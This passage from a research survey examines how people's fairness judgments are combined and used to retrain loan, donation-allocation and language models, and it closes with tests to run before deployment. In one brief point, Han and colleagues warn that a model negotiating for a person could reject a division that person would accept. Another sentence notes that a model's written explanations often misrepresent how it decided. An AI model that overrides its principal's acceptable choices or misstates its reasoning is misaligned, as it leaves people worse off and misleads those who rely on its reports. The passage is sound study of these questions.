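Feffer and colleagues discuss two alternatives, taking the median and picking one person at random to decide. Taking the median makes exaggeration less rewarding. Picking at random removes any reason to lie and lets a 30% minority decide 30% of disputes on average, but a lender that drew a new person for each application could treat identical applicants differently. The researchers also want people to deliberate before anyone combines their answers.

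### Models that vote on food donations

*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) used voting among people's models for a real organisation's decisions. 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, collects surplus food from shops and canteens, and volunteers drive it to organisations such as shelters and food pantries. Its staff chose the recipient of each donation by hand, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. Sending food to poorer areas could mean longer drives, so the choice of recipient affected several groups differently.

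Over a year, the researchers worked with three staff members, eight recipient organisations, six donors and seven volunteers, two of whom shared a model. Each participant made 40 to 50 choices between two possible recipients, described by features such as travel time, local poverty rate and weeks since the last donation. A program learned from these choices how much weight to give each feature. Fifteen participants also wrote a scoring rule by hand and compared it with the learned model, and ten of them chose the learned model to represent them. One preferred his own rule because he thought policy should follow principles rather than case-by-case reactions, even though his rule predicted 76% of his answers and the learned model predicted 90%.

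The two methods could also draw different values from the same person. One staff member wrote a rule that favoured poor areas, but her choices between recipients gave more weight to travel time. She kept the model learned from those choices because she considered such practical concerns more important. Her vote would have been different if the developer had offered only written rules.

For each donation, all 23 models rank every possible recipient, and the Borda rule combines the rankings. With m options, a model gives m − 1 points to its first choice, m − 2 to its second, and so on down to zero. Suppose three voters rank three options A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. Option A gets 3 × 2 = 6 points and B gets 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7, so B wins although most voters put A first. The rule favours options that few voters rank low. A loan decision has only two options, accept or refuse, so here the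 Borda rule would be the same as a simple majority vote. The Borda rule would be more useful to an agency that has to rank applicants for a limited number of grants.

All but one of the participants who discussed the voting weights wanted them to depend on people's roles. Averaging their suggestions gave the staff 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. With equal votes, the staff would have had 13%. Each staff member had about five times the influence of a recipient organisation. Participants said the staff should have more influence because they knew the whole operation. Even the donors gave donors little weight.

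Lee and colleagues tested the result on 1,760 past donations.

| | Staff's decisions | Voting models |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index (0 if all organisations receive the same number, 100 if one receives everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Donations going to the half of organisations that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

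The models spread donations more evenly and sent more to poor areas without longer drives, but this does not prove that voting made the distribution more even. Choosing recipients at random gave a still lower Gini index of 32, and the staff's decisions were uneven partly because they tended to remember recent recipients. A model built by the staff alone might have done as well, but Lee and colleagues did not test one. The shift towards poor areas is better evidence that people's preferences mattered, because random choice would not favour those areas.

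Participants said that involving several groups made the algorithm and the charity seem fairer. But seeing the other models could reduce trust. One volunteer trusted the charity less after learning that its staff gave little weight to poverty and access to food, although she still called the algorithm fair.

The people who ate the food had no vote. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients rarely knew how the service worked and that the charity had no contact details for them, so staff at the recipient organisations spoke on their behalf. All but one of the participants were white. The voting weights came from the participants, so the weights could not correct for the absence of anyone else.

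### Negotiating a shared measure

In *EARN Fairness*, 18 decision subjects had to agree among themselves. Each first spent an hour alone with a researcher, where they explored a credit model and ranked three of eight fairness measures. Conditional statistical parity, which compares groups within, say, one kind of job, came first for seven people. Counterfactual fairness came first for six and consistency for five, including two people who ranked those two measures equally. The researchers then formed three teams of six to separate people with similar preferences. One person did not attend. Each team had an hour to find a solution that every member approved, and the researchers did not intervene.

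The first team voted, dropped the least popular measures, and then split three to three between conditional statistical parity and counterfactual fairness. After discussing their reasons, members agreed to apply the first measure generally and use the second to re-examine a decision if someone complained.

In the second team, everyone presented their choices and nobody changed their mind. A vote failed because members accepted only unanimous decisions. They resolved the disagreement by combining conditional statistical parity with both measures of fairness between individuals.

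The third team held a debate, and two members did most of the arguing. The team put counterfactual fairness first because it reasoned that a model should exclude the influence of age, gender and nationality before anyone compares qualifications. It added conditional statistical parity second.

A points system would have given a different result. With three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third, conditional statistical parity scores 36, consistency 23 and counterfactual fairness 21. Yet all three teams adopted counterfactual fairness and only one adopted consistency. During the first team's discussion, a member objected that consistency requires an explanation of who counts as similar, a practical problem that the rankings did not show.

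The teams reached agreement partly by combining measures, which let every side keep something. They ranked the measures by priority but were not asked to agree on thresholds, and individuals' limits for gaps between groups had ranged from 0% to 30%. Nobody retrained the model to see whether it could meet the combined demands. All the participants were potential applicants, so no team had to persuade a lender whose profits were at stake.

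### Compromises by formula

*A Participatory Learning Framework for Multi-Stakeholder Decision-Making* (Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei, 2025) calculates a compromise between a bank, an applicant and a regulator. A model predicts a score from 0 to 1 for how well each possible decision would suit each party, and a formula uses the scores to pick a decision. The scores below are invented.

| Decision | Bank | Applicant | Regulator | Sum | Lowest score | Product |
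|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant the loan | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| Grant a lower amount | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| Refuse | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.02 |

A developer who maximises the sum of the scores grants the loan. The maximin rule selects the option with the highest minimum score, which is to lend a lower amount. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule compares each score with the best that party could get, and it also favours the lower amount here. The Nash bargaining rule multiplies the parties' gains over what they would have without an agreement. If they would all have zero, it selects granting the loan. But a bank can refuse a loan without anyone's agreement. If refusal is the starting point, the bank loses from both alternatives and the Nash rule leaves the refusal in place, so the choice of starting point determines how much power the bank has.

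In tests on real loan records, compromise rules generally did better on demographic parity than models built only for prediction, but were less accurate. Vineis and colleagues simulated the parties' preferences, however. They wrote rules for what a typical bank, applicant and regulator would want, added random variation, and assumed that nobody would misstate their preferences.

### Who judges which case

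All these methods start with judgments already collected. Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026), in *Feedback Gerrymandering*, show that an organisation can influence the result earlier, by deciding who judges which cases. Suppose Ana usually objects when a lender refuses self-employed applicants, and Ben usually objects when it refuses older ones. If Ana reviews an older applicant and Ben reviews a self-employed one, neither is likely to object, but both are likely to object if they swap cases. Either way, each person reviews one case and answers truthfully, and each case gets one review, so participation counts would not show the organisation's influence.

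Liu and colleagues wrote a program that predicts how people will answer from their past judgments and assigns cases to them to push a model in a chosen direction. The program must keep everyone's workload, the number of judges per case and any required mix of demographic groups unchanged. They tested it on recorded judgments of whether chatbot responses were unsafe and of how hazardous traffic looked in videos. Neither dataset concerns the fairness of decisions about people.

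In four chatbot tests, steering raised the share of new responses that the trained model flagged as unsafe by 5 to 63 percentage points, compared with the average for assignments that ignored people's past judgments. One of these rises, of 6 points, could have been due to chance. The largest and smallest effects came from two splits of the same dataset, so the risk is hard to predict. For the videos, steering moved hazard scores up or down by about 3.5 points on a 100-point scale.

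Assignments can change a model's decisions even when nobody picks them to favor an outcome. In the chatbot tests, models trained on different neutral assignments differed on between 0.2% and 13% of decisions. A developer who finds that feedback has a small effect should therefore check whether another neutral assignment would have produced it too.

Steering requires a record of each person's past answers. In the video test, the gap between models steered up and models steered down was 7.0 points with 288 past ratings per person. With 16 ratings, the gap was only 2.3 points, and it was no longer clear that using the right person's history helped. Participants in the loan study by Nakao and colleagues made about 35 marks each in one session, but an organisation that kept inviting the same panel could soon have a much longer record.

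Using a public rule that ignored past judgments to make half of the video assignments reduced the gap from 7.04 to 2.76 points, and participation did not fall. Requiring each person to judge a set mix of content also narrowed the gap for videos but did not clearly help for chatbot responses. Liu and colleagues recommend that auditors examine the assignment rules and what the organisation knew about people when it applied them. For loan decisions, a developer could assign all applications at random and publish the method beforehand.

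### Feedback that lowers a fairness measure

Some people's feedback makes a model look less fair, as happened with half of the participants' models in the study by Nakao and colleagues. Taka and colleagues raise the possibility of "bad actors" and suggest ignoring such people or leaving out particular answers. But they note that what counts as bad feedback depends on the choice of measure.

A person who lowers the demographic parity ratio may have misread the screen, be prejudiced, be trying to damage the model, or have a different idea of fairness. The last explanation is common enough to take seriously. In Luo and colleagues' study, 13 of the 18 people who wrote their own criteria wanted to protect groups that the usual legal categories leave out. Someone who wants the model to stop penalising applicants with unskilled jobs could lower the ratio for gender without thinking about gender.

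| Possible explanation | What a developer can check |
|---|---|
| Error | Show the same case again later, and ask a question that tests understanding |
| Prejudice | Show different people the same application with a different nationality, and compare their answers |
| Sabotage | Look for matching answers from several accounts, or marks made faster than anyone could read |
| A different idea of fairness | Ask for the reason, and see whether the person applies it to everyone |

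These checks can also mislead. Reviewers who are more lenient towards foreign applicants may be biased, or they may want to make up for past discrimination. The comparison shows how reviewers tend to judge as a group, so it cannot identify which of them are prejudiced.

Keeping only the feedback that raises the ratio is simpler, but it guarantees an apparent improvement. Even if people's marks had no real influence and the ratio moved only because retraining involves chance, some personal models would still score higher than the original, and a developer who kept only those would report an improvement. A developer who already knows that a higher ratio is fairer can train the model for it directly, without asking people for feedback.

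Rules for excluding feedback are easier to defend if the developer sets them in advance and they do not depend on whether an answer raises or lowers the measure. Lee and colleagues suggest judging quality by how long people spend on their models and how often they revise them. They also reduced the scope for prejudice by hiding the type and address of recipient organisations, which might have suggested clients' race, gender or age. In a loan study, however, hiding such details would prevent people from objecting to discrimination against foreigners, because they would not know who is foreign.

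### Fairness as a right

If eight of ten reviewers think foreign applicants should need a higher income than citizens, pooling, averaging and majority voting would all move the model toward that view. According to *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026), no survey or weighted vote can justify curtailing a minority's fundamental rights, so the majority's opinion would not weaken a foreign applicant's claim to equal treatment.

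One reply is to use people's feedback only to choose among models that respect rights and comply with the law. This works well for questions with several defensible answers, such as how many extra defaults a lender should accept to narrow a gap between groups. It works less well when people disagree about the limits themselves, for example whether using a postcode amounts to discrimination.

Defenders of participation can also point out that someone's opinion will prevail in any case, and that developers and managers are a much smaller group than the majority. This is a good argument against leaving the choice to experts, but it does not show that counting votes is enough. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* asks who was excluded, whether differences in power distorted the discussion, and which arguments affected the decision. It also advises against forcing an average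 when people have not reached consensus.

Another option is a rule that protects minorities. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) concerns voting rules for a series of decisions, where a group's influence over the whole series should match its size. Under such a rule, a 30% minority would win roughly three in ten disputes. This suits a town that chooses a new project every year, because people who lose one vote can win another. But a refused loan applicant gains nothing when the reviewers who sided with them win a different case. The rule would also give a prejudiced minority a share of the decisions.

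The negotiating teams required unanimity, which gives everyone a veto. Who the veto protects depends on what happens if talks fail. If the lender keeps its existing model and that model already discriminates, a single prejudiced participant can block the correction.

### When feedback can speak for society

A large number of participants does not justify an organisation's claim that its retrained model reflects society's values. The *Moral Machine* data in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* contained more than 18 million comparisons from 1.3 million people, but the participants had chosen to visit a website. Each had also answered only about 14 questions, too few for an accurate individual model. For that reason, *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* treated countries as the voters when it used data from the same website. This hides disagreement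 within each country.

The sample has to come from the population it is supposed to represent, through a method that gives everyone a known chance of selection. Weighting can correct moderate imbalances. For example, if people over 60 make up 30% of the population but 20% of the sample, each of them can count 1.5 times. But weighting cannot make up for groups that are almost entirely missing. If the online loan study by Nakao and colleagues were to represent the world, each of its two participants from Asia would need more than a quarter of the total weight, because well over half of the world's population lives there.

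Each case also needs enough judgments. If 40% of the public considered a rejection unfair, a majority of five randomly chosen people would still consider it unfair almost a third of the time. The three objections at the start of this section are therefore weak evidence of what most people think of that rejection, even if the five people had been a random sample.

Even a perfect sample shows only how people answered the questions they were asked, given the information they received. The organisation may still choose the cases, hide the reasons or ignore the result. In *Participation, Agency, and Algorithmic Accountability*, the research institute Data & Society warns that organisations may use public input as "a permission structure to justify bad outcomes". A claim to represent society is more credible if the organisation commits to a method of combining answers before it sees them, publishes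 how much people disagreed and lets outsiders check how the feedback changed decisions.

A lender that retrained a model on the marks from the first study by Taka and colleagues could accurately say it had used the judgments of 58 paid online participants, but not that it had consulted the public. To represent the views of its own applicants, it would need to sample those applicants, including the ones it had refused.

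## Training language models on human fairness judgments

A language model can read a loan application as the applicant wrote it, including a letter explaining a missed payment, and reply with a decision or advice for a loan officer. It predicts the next piece of text from the text before it, using billions of numbers, none of which stands for a single feature such as nationality. Participants therefore can't correct the model by lowering the weight of nationality.

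Researchers can still estimate how much an attribute affects a model's replies by changing it in the text and comparing the results. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) did this for job candidates and found that a model's scores varied with perceived gender, ethnicity and educational background. But the estimate only describes the model's behaviour, so researchers can't change that behaviour by editing the estimate.

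The easiest way to use people's judgments is to include them in the instructions that accompany each case. In fine-tuning, the developer collects cases with the answers people gave and trains the model further to make those answers more probable. Alternatively, the developer can train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers, and use the scores to choose between several answers or to train the first model.

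### How closely models match people

Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, gave language models the same questions that 150 people had answered in an earlier experiment. In these questions, the respondent is one of four pirates dividing ten items. In one question, the items are worth $236 to the respondent, who receives a trophy and a jacket, together worth $73, and says whether this share is acceptable. In other versions, the respondent can keep the share or swap it with another pirate's, and keeping it counts as judging it fair.

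Each division meets a known standard. A share is proportional if it is worth at least a quarter of the total (here $59) to the person who gets it. A division is envy-free if nobody would rather have someone else's share, but such a division often doesn't exist when the items can't be split. The study therefore includes weaker standards, such as the maximin share. To meet it, a share must be worth at least as much to the person who gets it as what they could secure by sorting the items into four piles and taking the worst one.

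| | Match with individual answers | Match with the most common answer | Envy-free shares judged fair | Proportional shares judged fair | Maximin shares judged fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 81% | 66% | 46% |
| Phi-4-14B | 67% | 82% | 97% | 64% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-70B | 63% | 82% | 82% | 58% | 42% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 61% | 68% | 100% | 47% | 0.7% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 60% | 69% | 96% | 48% | 0.3% |
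| DeepSeek-R1 | 55% | 60% | 95% | 53% | 11% |

The last three models have the strongest reasoning abilities, and GPT-5.6-Terra is the newest in the study, yet all three matched people less often than Phi-4, a much smaller model. This may be because, as the last column shows, people accepted a maximin share almost half the time, while GPT-5.6-Terra and Gemini-2.5-Pro almost never did. A model that reasons well can detect every case where another pirate has a better share, whereas a person may not notice or may not mind. Better reasoning would then make a model apply the rule more consistently than people do.

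Han and colleagues point out that a stricter rule is not safer, because a model negotiating for someone could reject a division that the person would have accepted, leaving everyone worse off. The models made more than 80% of the available swaps that benefited both sides, while people made fewer than half. Some people made swaps that helped another pirate but left themselves worse off, which most models never did.

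People's answers depended heavily on the form of the question. They judged 73% of shares fair when asked whether a share was acceptable, but only 31% when they could swap. Models are sensitive to the format too. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, found that models rarely produced the equal outcomes that people often favoured, yet GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently chose them from a menu. A developer should therefore collect training answers using the same kind of question the model will face in use.

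### Fine-tuning on 1,190 answers

Han and colleagues then fine-tuned two models on 1,190 of the human answers and tested them on 310 answers to other questions. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the model's original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. For a 5,000 by 5,000 table of weights, the addition is the product of two narrow tables, 5,000 by 32 and 32 by 5,000, so training sets 320,000 numbers instead of 25 million.

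The table shows how often the models matched individual people's answers. The last column is the score for giving the most common human answer to each question.

| What the respondent sees and decides | Phi-4 before | Phi-4 after | Gemma-3-27B before | Gemma-3-27B after | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own share: acceptable? | 55.7% | 78.7% | 32.8% | 70.5% | 88.5% |
| All shares: acceptable? | 27.4% | 79.5% | 79.5% | 79.5% | 84.9% |
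| All shares: keep or swap? | 80.6% | 88.1% | 70.1% | 16.4% | 88.1% |
| All shares and others' valuations: acceptable? | 5.7% | 64.2% | 37.7% | 64.2% | 79.2% |
| All shares and others' valuations: keep or swap? | 60.7% | 53.6% | 58.2% | 17.9% | 66.1% |
| Average | 46.0% | 72.8% | 55.7% | 49.7% | 81.4% |

Phi-4's average rose by 27 percentage points, but much of this gain came from the second and fourth rows, where the model switched from mostly answering "no" to answering "yes" every time. Its scores there, 79.5% and 64.2%, are just the shares of people who said yes. Gemma ended with the same two scores, so it probably also answered "yes" every time. On the swap questions, Gemma's accuracy fell below random guessing.

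Han and colleagues conclude that the models imitated the most common response instead of learning the spread of human views, and that the dataset is too small. It has only about 240 training answers for each of its five kinds of question. The conclusion about imitation needs a further test, because the researchers ran the models at a temperature of 0, so they always gave their most probable answer. A model that had correctly learned that 80% of people would accept one share and 60% would accept another would still answer "yes" to both. Researchers could check whether it had learned the difference by looking at the probabilities it assigned to each answer.

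The last column is also too high a standard, because each question has only about four human answers. If four people each answered by tossing a coin, the most common answer would still match 69% of their answers on average.

### Choosing between two kidney patients

Fine-tuning worked better in a study with more data and simpler cases. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) used the choices of 132 people, who each considered 40 pairs of patients and chose which patient in each pair should receive a kidney. The descriptions gave each patient's age, drinks per day and number of dependants. The researchers trained four open models on each person's first 30 choices, 3,960 in total, and tested them on the remaining 1,320. In a second version, people could also choose to flip a coin.

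| Share of people's choices predicted | Two options, before | Two options, after | With coin flip, before | With coin flip, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 54.3% | 69.3% | 40.9% | 57.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.9% | 73.6% | 45.9% | 59.4% |
| Qwen-3-14B | 58.0% | 76.7% | 45.2% | 65.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 56.1% | 72.1% | 41.4% | 56.4% |
| Small neural network | – | 76.6% | – | 66.6% |
| Decision tree | – | 77.6% | – | 64.4% |

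All four models improved by at least 13 percentage points. After training, for example, they chose the lighter drinker about as often as people did. When there were two options, a single decision tree beat the best language model by 0.9 points, but this is a difference of about 12 of the 1,320 choices, so the two are practically equal.

A developer whose cases fit into three columns has little reason to use a language model, since a decision tree is cheaper and people can read its rules. A language model should have the advantage with free text, such as an applicant's letter, which this experiment did not include. The test choices also came from the same 132 people as the training choices, so the result doesn't show how well the models would predict other people's choices.

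Before fine-tuning, none of the models ever chose to flip a coin. Afterwards they did so often, but more than 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped a coin. This could still be better than chance. If people flipped a coin in a quarter of all cases, a model that flipped at random would be wrong in 75% of its flips. Even so, a lender could not rely on such a model to identify the applications that people find hard to decide.

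### Where reward models get their labels

The pirate and kidney studies trained models on participants' judgments about who should get what. Two well-developed methods for making language models fairer use ideas of fairness from other sources.

Hall, Subbiah and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models*, trained a reward model to score each step of a language model's written reasoning. They generated 255,000 reasoning steps from BBQ, a set of questions that can lead a model to rely on stereotypes. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled 53,500 of the steps as biased and the rest as unbiased, and they trained the reward model on these labels.

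To make a decision, the language model reasons through the case 32 times. The reward model gives each chain of reasoning the average score of its steps, and the chains then vote on the answer with weights proportional to

Weight = e^(score/τ)

A small τ gives fairer-looking chains more influence. In one example from the COMPAS data, a chain that treated race as neutral scored 0.931 and rated the defendant low-risk. A chain that counted race against the same defendant scored 0.699 and rated the defendant high-risk. At τ = 0.2, the first chain has 3.2 times the weight of the second. If eight chains resembled the first and 24 the second, the low-risk answer would narrowly win. At τ = 0.8, the ratio is 1.3, and the high-risk answer would win.

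On the COMPAS data, the method reduced the gap in false positive rates between African-American and white defendants by 25% to 75% without lowering accuracy. It also narrowed gaps in comment moderation and in predicting people's occupations from their biographies. Instructions to avoid bias helped in some of these tests, but substantially reduced accuracy.

The labels are the study's weak point. Three of the researchers checked samples of 100 steps and agreed with GPT-4o-mini on 75%, compared with 88% among themselves. Hall and colleagues call the agreement with GPT-4o-mini substantial, but after correction for chance it is only about 0.25 out of 1. The correction is large because 79% of all steps are labelled "unbiased", and two people who each gave that label to 79% of steps at random would agree on 67%. *BiasTrace* (2026) criticises the study for relying on labels with agreement below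 0.3.

GPT-4o-mini also tended to flag any mention of a group, whereas the researchers considered the context. This may explain a failure in another COMPAS case, where a chain that mentioned a racial statistic but based its decision on other facts scored almost the same (0.744) as one that used race in its decision (0.745).

Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, do use human answers. Their reward model learns from PRISM, a dataset in which people from different demographic groups chose the better of two chatbot responses. If it gives the responses A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), it predicts that a person will prefer A with the probability

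P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Training makes the responses people chose more probable and adds a penalty for differences between groups. Suppose the model gives an average probability of 0.72 to the responses that men chose and 0.60 to those that women chose. Under the constraint that Choi and colleagues call demographic parity, the penalty rises until this gap of 0.12 falls within a set tolerance. The constraint therefore equalises how well the model predicts each group's preferences, whereas demographic parity usually requires a decision-maker, such as a lender, to accept men and women at equal rates. Their "counterfactual fairness" also differs from the usual meaning, because it compares average probabilities among people who share another attribute, such as age, without a causal model.

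On BBQ questions that lack the information needed for an answer, Gemma-2-2B's bias score fell from 14.7 to 6.8 with the parity constraint, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Two other models improved less. The comparison is with the original language models, not with a reward model trained on the same preferences without the constraint, so it doesn't show how much the constraint contributed.

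| Study | Source of the judgments | What they judged | Who defined fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | 150 participants | Whether their own share was acceptable, or whether to swap it | The participants |
| Dickerson and colleagues | 132 participants | Which patient should get the kidney | The participants |
| Hall and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | Whether a reasoning step was biased | The researchers, in their instructions to GPT-4o-mini |
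| Choi and colleagues | Participants in PRISM | Which chatbot response was better | The researchers, through constraints |

Both reward models may help reduce known biases, but neither learned what lay people consider unfair. A participant who objects to the use of a telephone in credit decisions could not influence either model. Even a reward model built on human preferences may reflect very few people. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that many preference judgments come from a very small pool of annotators, sometimes within the organisation that builds the model.

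### The most common answer as a target

Suppose 60% of people would call a refusal unfair. A model that always answers "unfair" matches 60% of individual judgments. A model that answers "unfair" 60% of the time, at random, reproduces the spread of opinion but matches only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of individual judgments. A developer who selects models by accuracy will therefore choose the first model, even though its answers don't show that people disagree.

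*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) instead measures the difference between the share of people who give an answer and the share of model replies that give it. The first model has a gap of 0.40 and the second a gap of 0. Using a similar measure, *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found that when people were almost evenly divided, many models gave the same answer almost every time. In the kidney study, people chose against the majority 17% of the time, while before fine-tuning the models did so in 0.2% to 6% of their replies.

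Developers can reduce the gap by training on the share of people who gave each answer instead of on the most common answer alone. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) reports that this cut a standard measure of the difference between models' probabilities and the spread of human answers by 32% on average, without lowering accuracy. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) found the clearest benefit in cases where people disagreed. Both methods need several judgments of the same case, and four per question, as in the pirate study, give only a rough estimate of the shares.

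Whether a model should reproduce the spread of human judgments depends on whether it advises or decides. A model that advises a loan officer can report that about six in ten people would consider a refusal unfair, and the officer can then look more closely. A model that decides has to accept or refuse, and drawing its answer at random to match public opinion would be another lottery. Using the most common answer is more predictable, but it is a form of majority rule, with its drawbacks for minorities. Han and colleagues also warn that if many systems adopt the same rule, they may all turn down the same cases. A sensible approach is to train the model to estimate the spread and use a separate, published rule to turn that estimate into decisions.

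A model can also match people's answers without matching their reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) compared the reasons people and models gave for moral judgments, including judgments about justice. The strongest models agreed closely with the majority's verdicts but gave a different mix of reasons. Such a model could misjudge a new kind of case in which its reasons and people's reasons lead to different verdicts.

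### Feedback from the people a model judges

No study published by early December 2026 seems to have retrained a language model on feedback from the people it makes decisions about. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* proposes comparing the model with human recruiters, who are on the employer's side of the decision. Participants in the pirate study answered questions about their own shares, but the treasure was imaginary.

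Learning from behaviour would avoid having to ask people for their judgments. *Density-Guided Response Optimization* (2026) trains models on what online communities already accept. The paper acknowledges that this captures the preferences of those who remain in a community and can reproduce harmful norms. A lender that used this method on its existing customers would leave out the preferences of everyone it had refused.

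Developers could ask decision subjects for their judgments using the methods from the loan studies. An applicant could read the model's decision and its stated reasons, mark what seems unfair, and suggest a better answer for fine-tuning. But a language model's explanation, unlike the weights of a logistic regression, is just more generated text. Hall and colleagues cite evidence that such explanations often misrepresent how the model reached its answer. If an applicant objects to a remark about their postcode, fine-tuning might remove the remark without removing the postcode's influence on the decision. The developer could check this by changing the postcode in the application.

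## Testing the retrained model before it is used

A retrained model can satisfy everyone who gave feedback and still treat other applicants worse than the old model did. A developer can check for this with six tests. The first four need only data and computing time, so it makes sense to run them before recruiting people for the last two.

| Test | Failure it detects |
|---|---|
| 1. Held-out data | Corrections that work only for the reviewed cases, or that harm applicants nobody reviewed |
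| 2. Repeated training runs | Changes that come from chance |
| 3. Several fairness measures | A gain on one measure that hides a loss on another |
| 4. Accuracy by group | Extra mistakes about one group that the overall accuracy hides |
| 5. Blind judgments by new participants | Better scores that other people do not see as fairer decisions |
| 6. The original participants' own criteria | Feedback that retraining lost or distorted |

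### Running the tests

The developer should first use held-out data to count the decisions that changed, in each direction and for each group. If 60 of 2,000 applicants move from refusal to acceptance and 45 move the other way, the acceptance rate rises by less than one percentage point, although 105 people get a different answer. If the lender refused the 60 newly accepted applicants in the past, its records can't show whether they would have repaid. The lender can find out by lending to a small random sample of such applicants before fully releasing the model.

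For the second test, the developer trains the model perhaps 20 times without feedback, 20 times with it and 20 times with the same number of random marks. If the demographic parity ratio falls between 0.68 and 0.74 without feedback and between 0.70 and 0.75 with it, comparing one run from each set could show anything from a gain of 0.07 to a loss of 0.04. The developer should also decide beforehand which run to release, because the best test results may be due partly to chance.

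The third test needs a main measure, chosen before anyone sees the results. In their first study, Taka and colleagues calculated two measures of fairness between individuals and five group measures for each of three features, for a total of 17 results per retrained model. At the usual 5% level, almost one of these would look significant by chance, on average. The other measures are still useful as warnings, and in the loan studies they often moved in different directions.

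Measuring accuracy by group matters most for small groups. If a group makes up a tenth of applicants and the model's accuracy for it falls by ten percentage points, that lowers overall accuracy by only one point. The developer should count wrong refusals and wrong acceptances separately, since they harm different people.

In the fifth test, people who gave no feedback look at applications on which the two models disagree. They see both decisions in random order, without knowing which model made which, and choose the fairer one or say that neither is fairer. If 60 of 100 independent answers favour the new model, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 70%, so the result is barely distinguishable from a tie. With 240 of 400, it runs from 55% to 65%. The developer should also report the answers separately for new acceptances and new refusals, because participants who like to see people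 get loans will prefer whichever model approves more of them.

Participants should also compare summaries of the two models, because judging single decisions doesn't reveal patterns across groups. People's judgments of single decisions can also differ a lot from their judgment of the whole system. In the online study by Nakao and colleagues, the share of decisions a person marked as unfair correlated only weakly (r = −0.22) with that person's rating of the system's fairness, explaining about 5% of the variation. None of the loan retraining studies included a blind comparison.

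The last test, which Nakao and colleagues call for, is to check retrained models against people's own criteria. The developer records each participant's criterion before collecting feedback, then calculates it for the old and retrained models on held-out data. For example, a participant may want gender never to affect a decision. If switching the recorded gender changes 40 of 1,000 decisions by the old model and 55 by the new one, retraining has moved the model further from what this person wanted, even if the demographic parity ratio has risen. The developer should report how many participants' criteria improved and how many got worse, because one large gain could hide many small losses in an average.

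### Levelling down

A lender can raise the demographic parity ratio without giving anyone a new loan. In the two-group example used to introduce the measures, the lender accepts 60 of 100 applicants from group A and 42 of 100 from group B. If it rejects eight more people from group A, the ratio rises from 0.70 to 42/52, or 0.81, which is above the usual minimum of 0.8.

Levelling down means making some people worse off for the sake of equality without making anyone better off. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) traces it to strict egalitarianism, the view that justice depends only on equality. A strict egalitarian would prefer a society where everyone is equally badly off to one where some people do better than others. The paper argues that researchers adopted this view by default when they chose their fairness measures, and that enforcing those measures causes avoidable harm.

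In the loan example, the harm from levelling down depends on which eight people lose their loans. The last row shows an alternative that helps group B instead.

| Change | Demographic parity ratio | Equal opportunity difference | Accuracy for A | Accuracy for B | Creditworthy people refused | Loans not repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.10 | 80% | 82% | 13 | 25 |
| Reject 8 from A who would repay | 0.81 | 0.06 | 72% | 82% | 21 | 25 |
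| Reject 8 from A who would default | 0.81 | 0.10 | 88% | 82% | 13 | 17 |
| Accept 7 more from B, of whom 4 would repay | 0.82 | 0 | 80% | 83% | 9 | 28 |

Rejecting eight reliable borrowers improves both fairness measures but lowers accuracy for group A from 80% to 72%. A developer who looked only at the fairness measures would miss the problem and approve the model. Rejecting eight people who would default is much easier to defend. The lender had been accepting such people more readily in group A than in group B, and a loan that someone can't repay may harm the borrower as well as the lender. Accepting more people from group B avoids levelling down but leaves the lender with three more unpaid loans.

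The objection is also weaker if the lender has a fixed sum to lend, because money it withholds from group A can go to group B. Nakao and colleagues expect that participants might judge decisions differently under such a limit, since they would have to consider who most deserves a loan.

The 2,637 "unfair" marks in their study suggest that lay feedback could lead to levelling down:

| | Model accepted | Model rejected |
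|---|---|---|
| Citizens | 57.6% (about 1,519 marks) | 20.1% (about 530) |
| Foreigners | 7.9% (about 208) | 14.4% (about 380) |

The model discriminated against foreigners, yet accepted citizens received four times as many marks as rejected foreigners. If each mark counts as a vote to reverse the decision, citizens have 989 more votes for rejection than for acceptance, while foreigners have only 172 more for acceptance than for rejection. A developer who followed these votes could narrow the gap between the two groups mainly by denying loans to more citizens.

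The marks can't prove that retraining on them would cause levelling down. Accepted citizens received 57.6% of the "unfair" marks, but that would be slightly less than their share if they made up, for example, 60% of the applications. An "unfair" mark also doesn't always mean that the participant wants the opposite decision. Nakao and colleagues retrained the model using the suggested feature weights rather than the marks, and without acceptance rates for each group, nobody can tell whether that change involved levelling down.

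### What agree-or-disagree answers can measure

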